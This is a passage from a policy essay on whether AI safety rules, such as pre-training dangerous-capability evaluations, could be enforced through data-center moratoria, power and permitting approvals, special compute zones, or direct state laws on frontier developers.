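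Data centers already finished could keep running. Whether their owners could install new chips depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the sponsors also left undefined. They define a data center to include its server racks, so a regulator could reasonably treat new racks as an upgrade. If regulators allowed new chips, a developer could greatly increase a campus's computing capacity without adding a building.

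### One AI safety condition out of seven

The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that ensured everything in this table and had also expressly ended the halt.

| What the laws must ensure | Main subject |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | AI safety, along with privacy, civil rights and well-being |
| Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics | Jobs and income |
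| New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills | Prices |
| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environment |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Local control |
| Governments do not subsidize new data centers | Public money |
| New data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards | Jobs |

Only the first condition concerns AI safety. It would require reviewers to make sure that AI products are "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from drug regulation, and do not threaten "the future of humanity". The sponsors left the agency, the tests and the acceptable level of risk to be decided in the later law.

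Approval before release is a stronger requirement than an evaluation, because reviewers could block a model's release. But a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it inside the company without any review, and someone could steal it before officials had seen it. The sponsors' conditions did not include incident reporting, protection of model weights or a power to stop a training run.

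Meeting the conditions also depends on Congress rather than on any developer. A company that tested every model thoroughly still could not build during the halt, and a careless company could keep training models at a large campus it already had. The halt would continue even if Congress passed a strong AI safety law but could not agree on how workers should share the gains from AI.

A later Congress could also end the halt even if none of the conditions had been met, because one Congress cannot prevent the next from repealing its laws. In practice, the conditions would be a starting position for negotiations.

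### Who would enforce it

The Energy Secretary would check compliance and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and any subsidies. The reports would not have to cover which models a data center trained.

The bill contains no fines or other penalties for a company that keeps building despite the moratorium. The Secretary could make future permits depend on compliance, but counties and state agencies issue most of the permits a data center needs, and the bill is unclear about whether this power covers those permits. The Justice Department could probably ask a court to stop construction. Neighbors would have more difficulty doing so because the bill has no citizen-suit provision like the one the NAACP used against xAI.

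Enforcement would therefore depend on whether the administration supported the halt, and the current Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, has been trying to speed up construction. Violations would at least be easy to detect in satellite images.

The bill also addresses companies that might build abroad instead. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover subsidies and labor standards as well as safety, so probably no country would qualify at first.

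### Who supports the halt, and why

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Sanders argued that Congress was far behind in understanding AI. The bill's findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

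Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. In her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she referred to an "existential harm" from AI, but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

Other supporters put more weight on local and environmental harm. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter the advocacy group asks people to send to their representatives, covers water, energy bills, climate change and disruption to communities. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June after towns in his New Jersey district rejected or paused data centers. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that by July he wanted to try pollution rules, siting standards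 and protections for electricity customers first, and to keep a moratorium as a threat.

Democratic leaders have been more cautious. Siegel quotes Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer as saying that Senate Democrats had not said "Don't build data centers". Kathy Castor, a senior Democrat on Pallone's committee, did not think Congress could simply stop everything.

In March the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). The politics have since shifted somewhat. Democrats won both chambers in November, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium in November.

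The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. *Daily on Energy* reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026). President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

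### The case against a national halt

Some opponents worry that the United States would stop building while other countries continued. The bill's own findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a pause or slowdown, but both made their support depend on other countries slowing down too. The sponsors rely on the bill's export ban to slow construction abroad. The ban could hold back many foreign projects that need American hardware, but not those with chips they already own or can get elsewhere.

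The halt might also do less for safety than its name suggests, because developers could keep training on existing campuses, use more of each campus for training, and find more efficient methods. The halt would favor companies that already have large campuses over rivals that don't, regardless of which companies were more careful.

It would also be very expensive. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of data centers to open nationwide in 2027. At the earlier figure of $30 million per megawatt, they would hold roughly $1 trillion of computing equipment, some of which would run services unrelated to frontier training.

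A supporter of the halt could point out that the largest campuses have been growing about tenfold every two years. Stopping that growth would probably slow the most expensive training runs and give Congress time to write rules. Whether the delay is worth its drawbacks depends on how dangerous those runs are and whether Congress would use the time.

### Faster construction in return for security

IFP's plan relies on how much AI companies value speed. According to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, a data center built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity for each chip cost only about $550 a year. A government that can get a developer power sooner can therefore ask for more in return than one that offers cheaper electricity.

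IFP proposed zones where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. It put this at about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time. It would still be about four times the largest campus operating in November 2026. In these zones the government would offer:

- federal land, along with other sites near nuclear plants or retiring coal plants;
- faster environmental reviews, through new exclusions and emergency procedures;
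- priority orders for turbines and transformers, which manufacturers would have to fill before other orders;
- loans and purchase agreements for new power plants; and
- help with security, including advice from intelligence agencies, background checks on staff and simulated attacks on the data centers.

In return, the companies that built, ran or used the data centers would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against "the most sophisticated attackers", and coordinate with the government on how to do it. IFP named seven existing standards, including the top level of the Defense Department's security certification for contractors. It acknowledged that even these would not fully protect a frontier data center, so the government would have to develop tougher ones.

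The exchange covers only one of the four kinds of safety condition, the security of model weights, so a developer could still protect a dangerous model perfectly during training and then release it to the public.

IFP focused on theft because it saw a market failure. Everyone benefits if hostile governments cannot steal powerful models, but a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that spend less. Faster access to electricity would make up for the cost.

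Congress has attached conditions like these to federal money before. Companies that take semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act must agree not to expand certain manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the terms.

IFP thought President Biden's Executive Order 14141 did too little to speed up permits, relied too heavily on clean power and set security requirements that were too weak. In a submission to the federal government, IFP (2025) made the same proposal of faster permitting in exchange for security commitments. President Trump's replacement order offered faster permitting without those commitments. This is a serious weakness in any such plan, because an administration eager to build can grant the benefits without requiring anything in return.

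### What companies and other bills propose

OpenAI has pitched "AI economic zones" to speed up data center permits. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* cites that pitch and objects that such zones give companies tax breaks without making them accountable to local residents. *No Free Ride*, from the think tank Third Way, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta have pledged to protect electricity customers and invest in the communities where they build. These pledges do not concern the safety of AI models. Third Way considers the pledges useful but wants binding rules.

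Among six prominent federal bills on data center construction and power, only the moratorium bill clearly contains an AI safety condition. The count is not a full census of what Congress considered. The reported terms of the other five deal with prices, power supply and permits:

- The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) would speed up permits and direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and grid upgrades.
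- The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a similar payment rule.
- The GRID Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own power source and disclose their utility use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).
- The POWER Up Act and the DATA Act, both mentioned earlier, concern how far federal electricity regulation reaches large customers and off-grid suppliers.

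The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act overwhelmingly, as News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported. In September a Democratic senator blocked it because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

BAAJA got further. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the House sent it to the president on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The White House celebrated its passage in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from one sponsor's office that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

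BAAJA makes both AI safety proposals harder to carry out. It addresses electricity costs, a complaint of many moratorium supporters, so some of them may lose interest in a moratorium. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes it as a major boost to the AI boom because it cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects. If every developer gets faster permits, the government can offer developers less in return for better security.

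### A ban compared with a benefit

Congress could impose either design. Its power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers data centers, and unlike a utility commission, it does not need to show that an AI safety rule relates to electricity.

The halt's main legal problem would be compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as taking the owners' property, but it suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. The Sanders bill has no end date and would stop half-built campuses, so developers would have a better claim than the Tahoe landowners did.

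A president could start parts of IFP's plan without Congress, because the government already has power to lease land and make loans. Other parts are legally doubtful. IFP argued that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries needed for national defense, might allow agencies to waive environmental reviews and override local zoning. But it noted that agencies had always done those reviews for projects under the Act. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the Act allows a waiver.

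The moratorium would cover every new campus, including one on private land with its own power plant. A zone would bind only the companies that chose to join, and those least interested in security might stay out. But a zone could impose security duties as soon as a company signed. Under the moratorium, any duties on how companies train or protect models would have to wait until Congress passed another law.

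A developer would join a zone only if the time saved was worth more than the cost of security. Suppose a 5 GW campus contains 4 GW of computing equipment, which costs $120 billion and lasts five years. Each month the equipment sits without power wastes $2 billion. If strong security added 5% to the cost of the equipment, or $6 billion, joining would pay off if it got the campus running more than three months sooner. But if the developer could build its own gas plant in Texas just as quickly, it would have little reason to join.

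The two designs also encourage different kinds of evasion. During a halt, every developer that wanted to build would have a reason to look for loopholes and lobby for repeal. A developer in a zone would be more tempted to accept the benefits and then neglect its promises. Once the campus was running, the government could not easily take back the time saved by a faster permit, but it could demand early repayment of a loan. It would therefore do better to spread some of the benefit over several years and continue it only while the developer kept passing security inspections.

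Congress could also combine the designs by halting construction but exempting developers that passed an independent safety review. Maine's legislators considered a similar exemption for data centers that would not strain the grid. A national safety exemption would reward careful developers, which the Sanders bill does not, and the moratorium would also bind companies that might ignore a voluntary zone. The exemption would amount to a federal license to build, so Congress would need to create or choose an agency able to judge AI safety before any developer could receive one.

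## Should AI safety rules rely on infrastructure approvals?

The table applies the five questions from the first section to every case so far, on the assumption that each body wants to require a dangerous-capability evaluation before a large training run.

| Case | Authority | Link to its purpose | AI expertise | Enforcement after construction | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC and PJM | No | None, unless AI controls equipment that affects the grid | No | Strong: metering and disconnection | Build off-grid |
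| Louisiana and Meta | Not under present law | None | No, but it can hire consultants | Weak: penalties fall on the utility | Choose another state |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | No | None | No | Power cuts, but only in a shortage | Build off-grid |
| January 2025 lease order | Probably | Good for national security risks | Some, from federal testers | Ending the lease, a drastic step | Use private land |
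| xAI's air permits | No | None | No | Strong for emissions, but slow | Run turbines first, or cross a state line |
| New York mining permits | Only over emissions | None | No | Weak: Greenidge kept running | Use grid or clean power |
| British Columbia | Doubtful | Weak, but better in its competition for power | No | Possible through a power agreement | Leave the province |
| Off-grid campuses | No | None | No | Air permits and gas supply | Already beyond the utility's reach |
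| Maine's bill | The legislature had it but did not use it | Not needed for a statute | No | None planned | Choose another state |
| West Virginia | The legislature has it; counties do not | Not needed for a statute | No | Possible through state certification | Choose another state |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Yes | Not needed for a statute | Left to a later law | Weak: no fines | Train on existing campuses |
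| IFP's special zones | Yes, by contract | Good, but only for security | Some, from intelligence agencies | Inspections and loan terms | Stay outside the zones |

The bodies that are best at enforcement have the least authority over AI. PJM can measure a campus's demand every few seconds and disconnect it, but only for reasons related to the grid. Congress could regulate any model, but the moratorium bill has no fines. A government has authority over the AI work only when it is writing a statute or bargaining over something it owns or can give, such as land or a loan.

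Developers had a way around the condition in every case, and often a short one. xAI needed to go only about a mile.

Few of the people who run these approvals are asking for safety conditions, either. Heatmap reviewed legislation in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and Indiana and found early rules on sales taxes, siting, energy, water, secrecy agreements and the cost of grid upgrades. Of the bodies in the table, only the Biden White House tried to impose terms on frontier models, and its order lasted six months.

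### Why the approvals are tempting

The first argument for relying on infrastructure approvals is that a data center is a physical thing, so it is easier to control than an algorithm or a trained model, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governments to intervene through computing power. Large clusters are detectable, officials can exclude people from using chips, computing is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

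A training campus has most of these properties to an unusual degree. Nobody can hide a gigawatt of demand from the local utility, and few campuses are that large. There are also few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A campus takes one to four years to build, which gives officials time to ask questions.

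A further advantage is that safety rules tied to power approvals can apply before any training begins at a campus, since the campus needs power first. A rule that applies only at a model's release comes too late to prevent theft of the model or loss of control over it before then.

Refusing an approval would also have real consequences for a developer. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* warns developers that a review may end with a project redesigned, deferred or abandoned, even after they have land and customers. Some of the means of stopping a data center campus already exist, such as the remote disconnection equipment in the central states. A new AI agency would need years to build anything similar.

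But the same research on computing power gives little support for using utilities as points of control. Sastry and colleagues illustrate their argument with twelve mechanisms, none of which is an approval for land, power or emissions. The mechanisms include an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware that would let several parties block a risky run.

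*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a different intermediary, the company that provides the computing. Such a company could secure models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. It knows who is renting which chips and for how long, while a utility knows only how much power the building draws. The approach is weaker for developers that own their data centers, such as Google, because they would be checking themselves.

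The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, is much keener on using infrastructure approvals. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends a federal moratorium until public protections are in place, along with public benefit conditions on all federal investment in AI. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for a ban on data centers on federal land or, failing that, conditions that would make them publicly owned. These proposals concern who controls AI and who benefits from it, and model evaluations are at most a small part of them.

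### Four objections, with replies

Power and air regulators have narrow mandates, and most safety conditions they wrote on their own would fail under the courts' limits described earlier. A legislature could widen those mandates, but needing a new statute removes much of the reason for using these regulators. People look to utility commissions and air regulators because they already exist and Congress has been slow. A legislature that has to pass a new statute anyway can give the job to whichever agency would do it best, and that is unlikely to be a utility commission.

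State utility commissions have no expertise in evaluating AI. One commission could probably hire evaluators, just as Louisiana's commission hired a consultant for the Meta case. But if twenty states did this, they would compete for the same few experts and might reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer would then have good reason to build in the state with the least demanding evaluators.

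A safety condition gives everyone involved in a permit something new to bargain with. Residents who oppose a data center campus because of noise or electric bills could use a missing evaluation to delay it, whether or not they cared about the model. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that local activists have already sued over permitting procedures. Officials who want the campus have the opposite incentive, and a county that expects hundreds of millions of dollars from a developer is a poor judge of whether the developer's tests were good enough.

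The reply is that opponents and supporters of projects try to influence every kind of permit decision, and legislatures handle this with fixed criteria and deadlines. That works for setbacks and noise limits, which a county can measure, but less well for AI evaluations, because experts still disagree about which tests to run and which results are worrying. States may also respond to delay by taking permitting power away from local governments. According to The Regulatory Review, some are already restricting the grounds on which local governments can refuse a permit, and West Virginia has gone further. A county that used its zoning power to regulate AI might lose its power to limit noise as well.

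Training a frontier model is legal. If officials think a developer's work is dangerous but have no law against it, they may be tempted to punish the developer indirectly by pressuring the company that sells it electricity. The developer would then lose its electricity without anyone having to prove that it did something wrong.

The US government has used a similar form of indirect control in banking. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation that targeted banks and payment companies instead of pursuing fraudulent merchants one at a time, because those merchants need a bank to take money from their victims' accounts. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud in payments it handled.

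But lawful businesses got caught up in it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included sellers of ammunition and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders that said they followed the law complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble with regulators. These lenders had not been charged with anything and had no hearing where they could defend themselves.

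The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. When the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some of its employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. Its inspector general had found in 2015 that the agency's role in the operation itself was minor, so the number of closures the government caused is still disputed.

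A utility would be in much the same position as those banks. Turning away an AI developer would lose it one customer, while displeasing its regulator could affect the rates it is allowed to charge, which are decided every few years. If a commissioner hinted that a certain developer was reckless, the utility might find engineering reasons to prolong its study of the developer's request. The duty to serve exists partly to prevent such treatment.

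The Supreme Court has since limited such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused the head of New York's Department of Financial Services of coercing insurers into dropping it because of its gun advocacy. The Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. The same rule would apply to an official who got a utility to stall a developer over its public statements on AI. The rule would not clearly protect a developer targeted for its models rather than its opinions.

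The reply to the Choke Point objection is that a published rule differs from informal pressure. If a statute specifies the test, gives the developer notice and lets it appeal, the developer has all the protections the payday lenders lacked, even if the penalty is a delayed grid connection. I think this answers the whole objection, but only for conditions that a legislature has authorized.

### One approval and sixty training runs

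The technical objections are harder to answer because they would remain even if a legislature solved the legal problems. An infrastructure approval happens once, but developers use a campus for many models over many years.

A 1 GW campus that opens after a single approval and runs for 15 years, with four large training runs a year, would complete 60 runs. If the commission reviewed the developer's safety tests when it approved the power supply, those tests would cover only models that existed before the first run. An air permit renewed every five years would add two more chances to review safety tests, making three in total, or one for every 20 runs.

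The commission could instead insist on approving each training run. Louisiana took 294 days to decide Entergy's case, and 60 consecutive reviews of that length would take about 48 years. Even 30-day reviews would take 1,800 days in total, about a third of the campus's life. The campus could do other work during the reviews, but the developer would have a strong incentive to train somewhere else.

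A commission that wanted to regulate only training would also have to distinguish it from serving users, a problem the rules on cryptocurrency mining did not raise. Electricity data can help somewhat, since demand from users tends to vary with the time of day. But much of modern training consists of having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and those attempts use the chips in much the same way as answering a customer does.

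A size threshold could also exclude a site capable of training a frontier model, which California and New York define as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Assume that 1 GW of computing power runs 700,000 chips, and that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips would perform 2.8 × 10^20 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about four days. A site that draws 70 MW, 56 MW of it for computing, would take about 74 days. Texas's Senate Bill 6 has a 75 MW threshold, so a safety condition limited to customers covered by that law would not apply to this site.

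A developer that wanted more computing power could link several such sites, as Microsoft has done with two much larger ones. Splitting a training run this way costs more and is harder to engineer, so a threshold would still deter some developers. A lower threshold would cover more of these sites, but also more data centers run by hospitals and banks. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from such controls, and they warn that better algorithms and hardware will weaken controls based on computing power. A rule that counts all of a developer's training, wherever it happens, avoids the problem of split sites, but it regulates developers rather than campuses.

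### Three designs for the same campus

The objections are stronger or weaker depending on who sets the safety rules and who enforces them. Here is how three designs would work for the 1 GW campus with 60 runs.

| | Commission writes its own conditions | Utility checks a certificate | Law regulates the developer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges safety | Commissioners and consultants | An AI regulator | An AI regulator or independent auditors |
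| Checks over 15 years | One, before opening | 15, with yearly renewal | As many as the law requires for each model |
| Main penalty | Refusing approval | Withholding or cutting power | Fines, or an order to stop if the law allows one |
| If the developer trains elsewhere | The condition does not follow | A state's certificate does not follow | The duties can follow the developer |
| New law needed | Yes, to survive in court | Yes | Already passed in three states |

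Letting the commission write its own conditions is the weakest design. The developer would probably win in court, and even if it lost, the condition would apply only once in the campus's life. Local governments have a similar tool in conditional use permits, which require a developer to meet specific conditions to use its land. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* recommends these permits for data centers generally, but the penalties for violating local rules can be weak. The guide cites Benton County, Arkansas, where a violation of the data center ordinance carries a $1,000 fine.

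### A certificate that the utility only checks

Water law offers a better model. When a dam needs a state certificate under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, FERC does not redo the state's water quality review. It can't license the dam if the state refuses the certificate, and any conditions the state sets become part of the license.

The safety certificate suggested earlier for Texas would work much the same way. For the 1 GW campus, the AI regulator could examine the developer's tests, its protection of model weights, and its plan for halting a run that goes wrong. The certificate might last a year. If the regulator revoked it, the utility would reduce the campus's power supply on a fixed schedule, slowly enough to protect the grid.

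This addresses the problem of expertise and gives the utility a lawful reason to treat an AI developer differently from a steel mill. It also gives the regulator great leverage. At the earlier figure of $30 million of computing equipment per megawatt, a finished campus loses about $490 million in equipment value during a 30-day wait for power. Few developers would risk that to avoid an evaluation. An official who withheld a certificate by mistake would cause the same loss, so the developer would need a quick appeal.

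The deadline for a decision matters as much as the legal test. Under section 401, a state that fails to act within a reasonable period, at most a year, loses its power to block a project or set conditions on it. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that California and Oregon had lost that power over dams on the Klamath River because they had agreed with the owner that it would withdraw and resubmit its application every year to restart the one-year limit.

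An AI certificate with a similar deadline could become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a proposed framework for mandatory evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish its evaluation in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the center's staffing. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed regulator could hold up a campus indefinitely.

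The law would also have to require the certificate from whoever directs the training. At Portsmouth, for example, a certificate issued to SB Energy would provide no information about OpenAI's models. The law would have to cover off-grid campuses too.

New York will soon have something like a certificate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of developers that have filed, and a utility could quickly check whether a customer is on it. But the statement covers only the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts, so the check would confirm that the developer had registered without showing whether its models were safe.

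### Laws that regulate developers directly

The rest of the RAISE Act has nothing to do with infrastructure, and neither does the California law it resembles. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both impose their main duties on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must:

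- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they test for them and protect unreleased model weights, and then follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally; and
- report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

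For the example campus, the developer would file up to 60 quarterly summaries over 15 years, or about one for each run. The summaries would also continue if the developer moved its training to another state. New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so a developer that trained in Texas and sold to New Yorkers would still have to comply. California defines the companies it covers by computing and revenue, without mentioning where they train.

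Both laws largely let developers set their own level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking that framework but not for choosing a weak one. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

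The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. An idle 1 GW campus loses $1 million in equipment value in about an hour and a half. Neither law gives officials an express power to halt a training run. A utility can halt one by cutting off power, which is the best remaining argument for linking safety rules to electricity.

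California has partly blocked the use of infrastructure approvals to enforce AI safety rules. State law overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a county or a city-owned utility required a dangerous-capability evaluation before a data center could open, that requirement would almost certainly be invalid. The provision does not mention state agencies, but the California Public Utilities Commission would still need authority from the legislature to impose such a requirement.

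### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to halt training by ordering the developer to stop. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, none of which depends on a permit or a grid connection: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress at the frontier.

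The testing principle goes furthest beyond the state laws. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), officials could block both commercial releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. That would answer the Choke Point objection more directly than a utility could, because the developer would deal with the agency that made the decision.

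Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, that Amodei considered capping the computing used for research but now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A cap slows careful and careless companies alike, while a capability threshold gives a developer a reason to improve its safeguards. Using the power supply as the main control would have the same drawback as a cap. Parekh describes the combined effect of the proposals as close to a "license to train".

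An order to stop training is also more precise than a power cut. Stanton reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, which it could do without turning off a data center. If a utility disconnected the example campus to stop one training run, it would also cut off every user the campus was serving.

Direct regulation also has gaps. Someone has to discover unreported training runs, and a company might ignore an order. Anthropic would also be helping to write rules for its competitors, which is a reason to examine the details carefully. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside the company. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation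 Congress passed.

States may therefore matter more for the next two years. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) often criticizes Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but strongly agrees on this point. A state could raise its fines, require outside tests or give a court the power to stop a training run. Each would be simpler than teaching a utility commission to evaluate models.

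Utilities and permitting agencies could still help such a regulator by sharing what they already know. A state could require every utility, air regulator and gas pipeline company to report sites that draw or generate more than, say, 50 MW for computing. The AI regulator would compare that list with the sites developers had declared and ask about any they had left out. No utility would have to judge a model, and a mistake in the list would lead to a letter of inquiry rather than a power cut. If a developer defied a court order to stop training, the regulator would already know which site was involved, and the court could direct the utility to disconnect it as a last resort.
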